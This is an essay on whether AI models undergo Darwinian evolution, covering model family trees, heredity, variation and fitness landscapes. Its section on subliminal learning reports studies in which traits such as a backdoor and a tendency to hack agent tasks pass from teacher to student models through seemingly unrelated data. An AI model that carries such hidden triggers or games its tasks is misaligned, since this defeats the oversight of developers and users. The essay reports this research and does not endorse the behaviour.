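One might count Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights, as a parent and the models derived from it as its offspring. These include OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a mathematics model from Nvidia. Both appear in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), which tests a method for checking whether one model descends from another.

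*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines such a family formally. A *model tree*, T = (M, E), consists of a set of models, M, and a set of arrows, E, that run from parents to children. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model has exactly one parent. In simplified form, the relation between the two is:

θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D)

θ stands for a model's weights, D for the data of the new task and FT for the fine-tuning procedure. Llama 3.1 8B is the root of its tree, OpenMath2 belongs to a later generation, and a fine-tune of OpenMath2 would belong to the next one. Two models fine-tuned separately from Llama are siblings. The parent file survives fine-tuning, so one parent can have any number of children, and fine-tuning multiplies models rather than just replacing them.

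These families can be very large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Models in the same family shared more traits than models from different families. But siblings tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent, which is unexpected in ordinary asexual reproduction. The researchers attribute this to fast, directed changes.

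A tree with one parent per model leaves out merging, in which developers combine the weights of two or more models. Having several parents doesn't prevent selection, since sexual organisms have two, but it turns the tree into a network. The formal definition also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but people can fine-tune an open-weight model without publishing the result.

The tree also includes each published model once, however many copies of it exist. Suppose 5,000 people download fine-tune X and none of them build on it, while 50 people download fine-tune Y and three of them publish fine-tunes of it. X has a hundred times as many offspring as Y if every copy counts as an offspring, but if only new fine-tunes count, Y has three and X has none.

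Either a model's copies or its fine-tunes can legitimately be counted as its offspring, but the two counts suit different explanations. Counting copies shows which existing models are becoming common, so it suits a distribution explanation. Fine-tuning can produce new designs, so fine-tunes matter more for an origin explanation. A claim about a model's fitness should therefore specify whether "offspring" means copies or fine-tunes.

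### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey (2023) asks what would make a person and an AI system evolve as a unit in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He takes as his precedent the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe joined and came to reproduce together. The main condition is that children inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect reproduction. Parents could arrange this by copying the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices. If a law or custom required everyone to do so, human–AI pairs would vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though the devices can't reproduce by themselves.

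Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind *ecological scaffolding* and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells, which made each community look yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used each sample to start a new community. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, yellow communities survived. Choosing by color made whole communities a unit of selection, and selection among communities outweighed the green cells' advantage within each well.

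The experiment supports the general principle, but a rule for people and their devices would be harder to maintain. A human generation lasts decades, during which AI companies may replace their models many times, so a child might inherit a parent's records and settings but probably not the parent's model. The inherited combination would also have to influence family size consistently enough for selection to have an effect.

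In 2026 Rainey distinguished three routes to a human–AI individual. In one, AI systems change through retraining and influence human evolution but have no offspring. He calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks it broadly fits today's large language models. In another, AI systems form their own reproducing lineages, which become partners of human lineages. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children, as in his 2023 proposal.

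Only the last two routes can produce a human–AI individual, because on the first the combination never reproduces. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* applies the same standard to animals and their microbes and concludes that a host and a microbe that don't reproduce as a whole are not a unit of selection.

"Persistence without descent" describes ChatGPT well but Llama poorly, because Llama's weights have many descendants. Open-weight models such as Llama already have part of what Rainey's second route requires, but they lack a lasting partnership with particular human lineages, since a family can switch models at any time.

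Rainey's example of a business seems more practical. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company put its routines, knowledge and training methods into a portable AI system, it could copy the system to a new location, recruit new staff and create a second company much like the first. Companies could reproduce this way far faster than humans do, and their owners would have commercial reasons to do it.

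The people in such a combination might not stay in charge. Rainey points out that the ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes and became subordinate to the rest of the cell. All of this is a possibility, not an observed trend. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary of Rainey's work with Michael Hochberg, describes the idea of a single human–AI individual as speculative.

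### Selection without reproduction

The philosopher François Papale argued in a 2021 paper that selection does not need reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with simulations. It replaces heredity with *memory*, the stability over time of the mix of variants in a population. Memory can come from resemblance between parents and offspring or from a lasting change to the environment. Fitness then means a thing's capacity to increase the proportion of similar things in the population through its interactions with the environment.

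Their simulations contain two types of unit, A and B, which the environment produces at random. The units have no offspring, and at regular intervals an extinction removes them all. Some units alter their surroundings in ways that make more of their own type appear later. Biologists call such changes *niche construction*, and a beaver's dam is the standard example. In one simulation, the environment initially produced B at twice the rate of A, but only A altered its surroundings. With unlimited resources, A made up 83 percent of the population after two extinctions.

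Persistence also mattered. When both types had the same production rate and neither altered its surroundings, B became more common because it lasted 20 time steps and A only 10. When both altered their surroundings and A did so twice as effectively, they ended up about equally common. When A was four times as effective, it dominated. Papale and colleagues also ran the model on a grid of 100 compartments, only one of which produced A at first. At each extinction, every unit had a 1 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring compartment instead of disappearing. After 35 extinctions, A had almost completely replaced B across the grid.

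On this account, ChatGPT could be subject to selection without having offspring, either by outlasting its competitors or by changing its surroundings so that similar products become more likely. It may have done the latter. Its users learned to expect a chat window, and text by and about ChatGPT spread across the web, where other developers collect training data. Some later chatbots from other companies have wrongly identified themselves as ChatGPT.

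A definition this broad may include even very simple processes. For example, hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because of how they interact with the waves, so the mix of pebbles changes. One can call this natural selection, but it doesn't produce complex structures such as eyes.

Papale and colleagues' simulations do not produce new designs either, because they contain no mutations. They explain only how existing types become more or less common. Papale and colleagues accept that explaining new traits would require the population to keep producing new members, so that small variations could accumulate. They also say that the population must be large enough to avoid drift. A few long-lived chat products that companies update in place don't meet these requirements well. Differences in persistence might determine which of them still exist in ten years, but most of their new features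 would come from engineers changing each product.

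## Heredity and variation from one AI system to the next

A file of weights can have many offspring, so we can score how closely they resemble it (H) and how much they differ from one another (V). Selection needs both, because people can choose a better model only if the offspring differ, and that model's qualities must then carry over to later ones through resemblance.

### The error threshold

In the 1970s, according to *Viral quasispecies*, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed a theory of the earliest self-copying molecules that sets a limit on copying errors. Take a molecule with L units, such as the letters of an RNA strand, that leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. Let u be the chance of an error at each unit. A copy is perfect only if all L units come out right, and the chance of that is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL) when u is small. The fittest type keeps its place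 only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to errors:

σ e^(−uL) > 1, and therefore u < ln σ / L

For a virus with 10,000 letters that leaves twice as many copies as its mutants, ln σ is 0.69 and the threshold is 0.000069 errors per letter, or about one error in 14,400 letters. *Viruses in astrobiology* puts the error rates of RNA viruses between one in a million and one in 10,000, so some are near such a threshold. Bacteria make one error in a billion to ten billion letters. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains that above the threshold, the fittest sequence disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences.

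The longer the thing being copied, the more accurate the copying has to be. The eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. With the same twofold advantage, the threshold is about one error in 185 billion bits. Computers can copy this accurately by checking the copied file against a short code calculated from the original and repeating the transfer if the two don't match. The formula is also too strict here because it treats every error as the loss of the whole advantage, whereas changing one bit of one weight usually makes no noticeable difference.

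Boudry and Friederich ask whether mutations in AI will come from copying errors or from designers. At present the mutations come almost entirely from designers and the training they run, since computers catch nearly all copying errors.

### Copying, fine-tuning and retraining

Exact copying has nearly perfect fidelity of heredity (H) but adds no variation (V). Fine-tuning also scores high on H. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights, and training usually changes most of them only slightly, so it normally keeps the parent's languages and general knowledge. Fine-tuning also adds to V, since developers can train the same parent on medical records, computer code or fiction and get different offspring. Because it combines high H with new variation, fine-tuning is the nearest thing in AI to heredity in a paradigm case.

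Merging has a high H too, but it can reduce V. If each offspring were the average of two parents picked at random, the variance of a trait (how widely its values are spread) would halve every generation. Genetic inheritance doesn't have this effect because genes pass from parent to offspring intact. Merging by averaging weights is closer to this kind of blending, although the merged network doesn't necessarily behave like an average of its parents. The parent files also survive, so merging doesn't remove the original variants from the population.

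Retraining is much harder to score. A model pretrained from scratch inherits no weights, but it may inherit data, code and staff knowledge. It can also inherit from the outputs of older models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data, filter it, label which answers are better and judge other models' work.

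Heredity requires a model to resemble its predecessor more than it resembles other models. Two successive models from one company may know the same facts because both learned from the web, but a rival's model learned from the web too. Private data, in-house code and the outputs of the company's older models are better candidates for a source of heredity, because rivals have less access to them. A company's preferred tone could pass from model to model this way, but a quirk that depended on one model's particular weights would probably disappear.

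H for retrained models is therefore intermediate at best, and low for some traits. Their V is also limited because few companies can afford to train a model. Successive models can differ greatly, but selection has few variants to act on.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues' study of Hugging Face provides the most evidence on heredity among models. They collected each model's *metadata*, a structured record that can list its licence, languages, task and parent. The record also shows whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a *quantization*, which is a version that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. They built family trees by linking each model to its recorded parents.

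The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. In the whole collection, some families are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the words in two models' metadata, giving rare words more weight. They used only fine-tunes, since quantizations and adapters seldom have offspring. Resemblance generally weakened as the number of generations between two models rose and as the path between them in the tree got longer. Other ways of comparing the text gave broadly similar results, as did comparing *model cards*, the pages on which developers describe their models.

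Several traits tended to change in one direction from parent to child:

- Licences changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs. The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed it. Most led from restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones, sometimes despite the parent's terms.
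- Languages became fewer, and English increasingly replaced the others.
- Tasks changed in 23 percent of pairs, and 95 percent of those changes followed a single order, from basic processing of text or speech towards classification and reinforcement learning.
- Model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent's card.

The metadata that Laufer and colleagues treat as a model's DNA is only a description that developers or their software write. They did not compare the weights. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, even if the model can still write French. Software may also partly explain the surprising finding that siblings were more like each other than like their parent. About 30 percent of the cards of derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so siblings may share wording that came from the same program.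 The study is good evidence that related models have similar descriptions, and H is probably higher for the weights themselves.

The records also omit any parent that a developer doesn't declare, and they treat models of different sizes from one release, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, as unrelated.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the consistent changes reflect pressure from the market or from developers' habits. Even if they do, that would not make them cases of selection. In the Price equation, a child model whose licence is more permissive than its parent's adds to the transmission term. The selection term depends on whether permissively licensed models have more children than other models, and counting changes from parent to child doesn't measure that.

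### Whether imperfect inheritance belongs to selection

Some philosophers would put all such changes outside selection. *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?* (Bourrat 2019) distinguishes two ways of understanding the question in its title. On the "contextual" view, which Bourrat attributes to Godfrey-Smith, selection is one of several processes in a population, and offspring need only resemble their parents to some degree. On the "pure" view, selection is the only process at work, so inheritance must be perfect, because any change between parent and offspring is a mutation.

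Bourrat's example has two individuals, one 2 units tall with two offspring and one 4 units tall with four. The offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, and average height rises from 3 to 3.38. If they had inherited height exactly, the average would have risen to 3.33, so selection accounts for 0.33 of the increase and imperfect transmission for the remaining 0.05. Bourrat would call this second part mutation if it came from unreliable copying of whatever determines the individuals' height. He adds that mutation need not be random, so an engineer's deliberate change can count too.

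On the pure view, selection among AI models is the unequal spread of exact copies, and fine-tuning adds mutation. Adopting this view changes the terminology more than it changes what AI systems could evolve. Bourrat agrees that complex adaptations need new variation, so a population under pure selection alone could never evolve them. The contextual view is more useful for placing AI between marginal and paradigm cases.

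Bourrat also argues that whether inheritance is perfect depends on how finely we describe the trait. For example, fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a model by a tiny amount, so almost no weight is inherited exactly. But if the trait is simply whether a model can translate French, the fine-tuned model may inherit it perfectly. Anyone who scores H should therefore specify the trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

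In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can inherit a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model in a standing instruction that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

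This seems to happen because a model's preferences and its choice of numbers depend partly on the same weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this by calculating how much more probable each list of numbers was under the teacher's special instruction than under a neutral one. That difference hardly predicted the effect of a single list on the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But after 200 training steps on lists with similar differences, many tiny effects had added up, and the correlation with the student's total shift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

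In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. The researchers also proved that if the two start with the same weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

Subliminal learning depends on the model's instructions and on the training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none. The rate before training was 9 percent. They also found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of just an adapter, and concluded that the effect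 was a by-product of LoRA, a common way of training adapters.

Feng and colleagues have since corrected that conclusion. They chose the best training speed for each adapter size and used 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. Full training can also pass on the trait, but it needs far more data. Small adapters strengthen the effect by limiting how the model can change, and other such limits strengthened it too.

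Showing that a trait can last in a lineage takes more than one training step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a liking for owls through ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers the previous generation had written. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The trait was inherited but gradually weakened, with no selection maintaining it.

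Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because many of those teachers' outputs passed the numbers-only filter, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner. In a separate lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its outputs, and the trait was not passed on.

A model can also inherit a trait that a test of its behaviour misses, much as a person can carry a gene without showing its effect. Without its standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted towards the teachers'. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the untreated base model made the base model mention owls, even without the instruction.

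*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of other traits: better letter counting, a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue) and a tendency to hack in agent tasks. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge model could pass on a trait through its scores alone, even though the student trained only on its own outputs.

But many traits pass poorly from one system to the next or change on the way. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher given only a written instruction passed on a simple preference in just one of four models, and failed to pass on complex statements such as "AI is superior to humans". *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that backdoors that make a model refuse requests passed only weakly to students trained on a teacher's text, and more strongly to students trained on the probabilities the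 teacher gave to possible outputs.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that the amount of data affects how accurately, as well as how strongly, a student model inherits its teacher's traits. With few examples, a teacher that liked tigers could produce a student that liked lions. The teacher's favorite animal stood out above all others in the student for two of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000.

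For retrained models, the important case is a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer in this case, but weak transfer can still matter with enough data. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed all identity names from its output and trained Google's Gemma on the result. After training on 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked GPT as its most likely identity. Feng and colleagues caution that some transfer between different models may come from subtle clues in the text that filters miss, but a successor would inherit the trait either way.

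Subliminal learning thus raises H mainly among models that already share a base. It can also spread traits that developers never chose. If they train many students on the outputs of a teacher that is good at mathematics, the teacher's preferences may pass on too. Biologists use the term *hitchhiking* for a similar process, in which a gene spreads because it lies near a useful one.

### Tangled lineages

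A model can get traits from outside its own line of descent through distillation or merging, or because companies copy one another's published methods and hire one another's staff. Biologists call transfer between contemporaries *horizontal transmission*, in contrast to vertical transmission from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that as developers share improvements across lineages, the lineages become entangled and natural selection "loses traction".

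Bacteria complicate this argument. They exchange genes especially often, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. A bacterium can pass a small ring of DNA to a neighbour, sometimes of another species, and that ring may contain a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. When the antibiotic is present, the neighbour survives and its daughter cells inherit the gene. Selection for resistance is strong even though the gene has crossed between lineages.

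The effect of borrowing depends on whom the borrowers copy. In the earlier example of four plants, the tall ones (height 2) had three times as many offspring as the short ones (height 1), and exact inheritance raised the average height by 0.25. Suppose instead that offspring borrow indiscriminately, each getting half its height from its parent and half from the population's average. The offspring of short plants are then 1.25 tall and those of tall plants 1.75. The average rises by 0.125, so the response to selection is half what it was with exact inheritance.

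If the borrowed half always comes from tall plants, the offspring are 1.5 and 2 units tall, and the average rises by 0.375, which is more than it would with exact inheritance. The selection term is still 0.25, and the other 0.125 comes from the choice of whom to copy.

AI companies tend to borrow selectively, since they try to copy what works. This can speed up improvement, but a smaller share of that improvement then comes from selection among models. Borrowing also reduces variation. Once every company has adopted a method, it no longer gives any model an advantage over another, just as antibiotic resistance gives no advantage when every bacterium has it.

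Boudry and Friederich's claim is therefore plausible for retrained models. A bacterium gets most of its genes from its parent cell even if it picks up a few from neighbours, whereas a retrained model gets no weights from its predecessor and takes much of its data and many of its methods from a shared pool. If one company's model succeeds, its successor may resemble it little more than a competitor's next model does. The claim is much weaker for open-weight families, because a fine-tuned model starts with all the weights of one parent, and Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of descent.

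## Whether small changes to an AI system have small effects

Faithful copying and plentiful variation don't help much if nearly every change ruins what it alters, which is why C, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, matters. Eyes could evolve in small steps, but a thief can't open a combination lock that way, because a code with three of its four digits right works no better than one with none.

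### The NK model

Biologists study this difference with the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and others proposed in the late 1980s. An organism in the model has N genes, each in state 0 or 1. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. As *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) explains, the model draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of those states, and the organism's fitness is the average of its N contributions.

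Suppose one gene changes state. Its own contribution takes a new random value, and so do the contributions of the genes that depend on it, of which there are K on average. The other N − K − 1 contributions stay as they were. The correlation between fitness before and after the change equals the share of contributions that stay the same:

ρ(1) = 1 − (K + 1)/N

With 20 genes and K = 0, the correlation is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so neighbouring organisms have almost the same fitness. With K = 10 it is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. With K = 19 it is zero, and an organism's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) converts the correlation into the distance over which organisms remain similar in fitness, −1/ln ρ(1). This distance is 19.5 random changes for K = 0 and 1.3 for K = 10.

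When K is 0, each gene has a best state regardless of the states of the others, so the landscape has one peak and a population can climb it one gene at a time. An organism is on a peak if it is fitter than all 20 of its neighbours. When K is 19, the chance of that is 1 in 21, so the 1,048,576 possible organisms include about 50,000 peaks. A population that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck on one of them. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* adds that the peaks get lower as K increases.

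### Stepping stones in Avida

The NK model fixes the ruggedness of a landscape in advance, but ruggedness can also depend on what the environment rewards. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues showed this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Its descendants could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they match.

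EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 where the researchers rewarded only EQU, although these populations went through more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular stepping stone was necessary. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

The path to EQU sometimes included harmful mutations. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. The mutation just before it had cut the program's fitness by more than half, and EQU disappeared when they reversed that mutation. A population can therefore cross a narrow fitness valley if a harmful variant survives long enough to leave offspring.

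The programs mutated in the same way in both sets of 50 populations, and only the rewards differed. C therefore depends on the standard of success as well as on the thing that varies. For AI systems, at least three landscapes matter, and only adoption is a measure of fitness:

- Training loss: how large a network's errors are with each possible setting of its weights.
- Design performance: how well a network works after training, for each choice of architecture, data and *hyperparameters*, which are settings of the training process.
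- Adoption: how many copies or fine-tunes a finished model gets or, for a product, how many users.

### Training loss and the weights

Training a network usually relies on local smoothness. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. If tiny changes had unpredictable effects, this calculation would be useless.

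Earlier research found smoothness over longer distances too. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues found curved paths of low loss through the space of weights that connected separately trained networks, a property called *mode connectivity*. The same year, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues averaged the weights from different points in one training run, and in 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. The averages often performed better than the individual networks. This suggests that regions of high loss don't separate those networks, which helps explain why merging models can work.

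*Evolution strategies* explore the landscape by changing all the weights at random. In each round, a program makes n variants of a parent model. Variant i has the weights θ + sε_i, where θ stands for the parent's weights, ε_i for a list of random numbers, one per weight, and s for the size of the change. The program scores every variant on a task and then moves the parent:

θ_new = θ + (η/n) Σ Z_i ε_i

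Z_i is variant i's score, in standard deviations above or below the average, and η sets how far the parent moves. The parent moves towards the changes in variants that scored above average and away from the changes in those that scored below it.

Many researchers assumed that evolution strategies couldn't work with billions of weights. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more variants per round for networks with a few million weights at most. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 per round for models with up to eight billion. They mainly tested the models on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A Qwen model with three billion weights improved from 10.0 to 60.5 percent correct. It reached only 32.5 percent with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that, unlike evolution strategies,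 calculates slopes. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), however, reported that evolution strategies came within three or four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the direct method is ineffective and unstable at this scale, because a random change to billions of weights points almost at right angles to any useful direction. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) suggest why it can work anyway. They trained one copy of a four-billion-weight Qwen model with evolution strategies and another with GRPO, on four tasks in turn. The two copies reached similar accuracy. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, but mostly in directions that hardly affected the tasks. Accuracy didn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two copies. Much of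 the landscape around a pretrained model is thus flat, with slopes in relatively few directions.

Evolution strategies can improve a model even if none of its variants is better than it is. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. Many variants beat their parent at first, but partway through training nearly all of them scored worse, and the parent kept improving. Scores fell as the random changes got larger, but the ranking of the variants remained informative, because changes that did relatively little harm at full size also tended to do relatively well when the researchers shrank them.

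Natural selection would work less well at that point. If only variants that beat their parent could reproduce, a whole round might produce none that qualify. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by combining information from all the variants, including the failures, to make the next parent. Smaller random changes did produce some variants that beat their parent, so natural selection could still work with changes of that size.

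Useful variants seem to be more common near larger models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random variants of each of several Qwen models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The share that outperformed the original increased with the model's size. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. A model with 0.5 billion weights eventually got worse with 8 or 16 variants per round and kept improving only with 32 or 64. The number of variants mattered much less for models three and six times as large.

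Gan and Isola found that most of the better variants were specialists, which improved at one task and got worse at others. Pretraining loss averages over many kinds of text, so it can be almost flat around a model even where performance on each task rises and falls steeply.

Gan and Isola also had the 50 best of 5,000 variants vote on each answer, which improved scores about as much as standard training methods did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded these gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights. They ran one frozen model with many different sets of word preferences, each random but fixed, and had the versions that worked best vote. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for variants with altered weights. Averaging the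 weights of selected variants instead gave 62.0 percent. Because voting can produce such gains without any change to the weights, the gains are weak evidence about the landscape. Gan and Isola's direct count of better variants is stronger evidence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* why such small changes can be so useful. They adapted 18 models to 17 tasks by adding one list of numbers, the same for every input, to the signals in each layer. Average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, practically the same as with an ordinary adapter. They conclude that the pretrained models already had the necessary abilities and that a small change was enough to bring them into use.

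If they are right, a nearby variant can do better at a task without having a new ability. In a related test, Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of an ordinary adapter's effect that was the same for every input. This preserved 92 percent of the gain when the task used a rule the model could already follow, but only 74 percent when the rule was arbitrary and the model had to learn it.

The weights of a large pretrained model have high continuity (C) for average performance, but individual traits can be more fragile. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training with evolution strategies lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that real fine-tuning departs systematically from the theory that unrelated changes almost never damage a model's safety training.

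### Architectures and training settings

Architectures change in discrete steps, so researchers count two designs as neighbours if they differ in one component. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) used a public collection of 15,625 small image-recognition networks with known accuracy. Each design has six connections with five options each, so it has 24 neighbours. The researchers started from every design and kept moving to the best neighbour until no neighbour was better.

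| Accuracy figures used | Designs better than all their neighbours | Starts that reached the best design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

The random case agrees with the NK model's prediction of 15,625/25 = 625 peaks. The real landscape has far fewer, so it is fairly smooth. But training the same design twice gives somewhat different results, and this noise makes the landscape look more rugged to a company that can afford only one training run per design. Smoothness also varies between collections of designs, and *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) found the least similarity between neighbours in NAS-Bench-101.

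Hyperparameters usually have smooth landscapes too. In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) mapped more than 1,500 landscapes for six kinds of model. Most were fairly smooth, with a plateau of good settings. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch and varied two settings: the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the number of examples per step. Plotted against these settings, the loss formed a single bowl with a nearly flat bottom.

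The border between training settings that work and those that fail can be very irregular. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, trained a tiny language model on Shakespeare with many combinations of learning rates. Near the border, very small changes switched the outcome back and forth between success and failure, and similar patterns appeared at every magnification. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) had reported the same for even smaller networks.

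Designs therefore score high on C where engineers normally work and very low at the border. A single number would not show this difference, as O'Connor objected. These experiments also change only a few predefined features, so they provide little evidence about larger changes, such as a new type of architecture or a new source of training data.

### Prompts, code and edits by language models

Small differences in wording or format can have large effects on a model's measured performance. Gan and Isola examined 1,319 school math problems, graded by a program that accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. On 19.0 percent of the problems, the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong form, and the voting variants of the model fixed the form. On another 12.3 percent, the variants corrected the answer itself. A line in the prompt about the marker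 could plausibly affect hundreds of these problems, while many other wording changes would affect none.

Some short instructions have large effects. In the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, most of the fine-tuned model's new preference disappeared without the standing instruction from its training. The landscape for prompts is therefore probably flat in some places, where rewording makes no difference, and drops suddenly in others.

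Code is fragile in a similar way, so it scores low on C if the changes are random. The first program to perform EQU in the population that Lenski and colleagues traced had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function. In ordinary software, one missing bracket can stop a program from running.

Language models make this landscape easier to cross because they can propose several changes that work together. Suppose an improvement requires changes to three lines of code, and changing only one or two of them breaks the program. If each line has 1,000 possible replacements and only one is right, replacing all three at random succeeds once in a billion attempts. A language model that generates edits suited to the code's purpose might succeed once in 50.

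*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes two ways for a population to leave a low fitness peak. It can go through a small change that lowers fitness, or a large mutation can move it to a distant, random point. Biologists call such a mutant a "hopeful monster". A language model can make an equally large jump that isn't random. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve both use language models to generate variation.

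A program probably has much the same fitness after a sensible edit by a language model, but not after a random change to its characters. C depends on what counts as one step, so it is higher for code that language models edit, even though the code itself is no less fragile. The model's knowledge supplies part of the design, so selection explains less of it than it would with random mutations. A language model might also reject changes that seem senseless, such as the harmful mutation that made EQU possible in Avida.

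### From smooth loss to adoption

A smooth decline in loss may not bring a smooth rise in adoption, because usefulness often has thresholds. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it finishes 36 percent of its jobs. At 99 percent, it finishes 61 percent. This small improvement would make the agent useful to a customer who needs it to finish at least half its jobs.

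Customers have different thresholds, so total adoption changes more gradually. If their requirements ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent of jobs, an improvement of one percentage point per step would still raise the share of satisfied customers from 36 to 61 percent.

Improvements that fall short of a threshold can also go unrewarded. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when rewards are sparse, as with all-or-nothing scoring, and there are too few variants, almost none of the comparisons between variants provide a usable signal, and training stalls. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had a similar problem. A company may see no change in sales if its model improves slightly but is not yet good enough for a new use.

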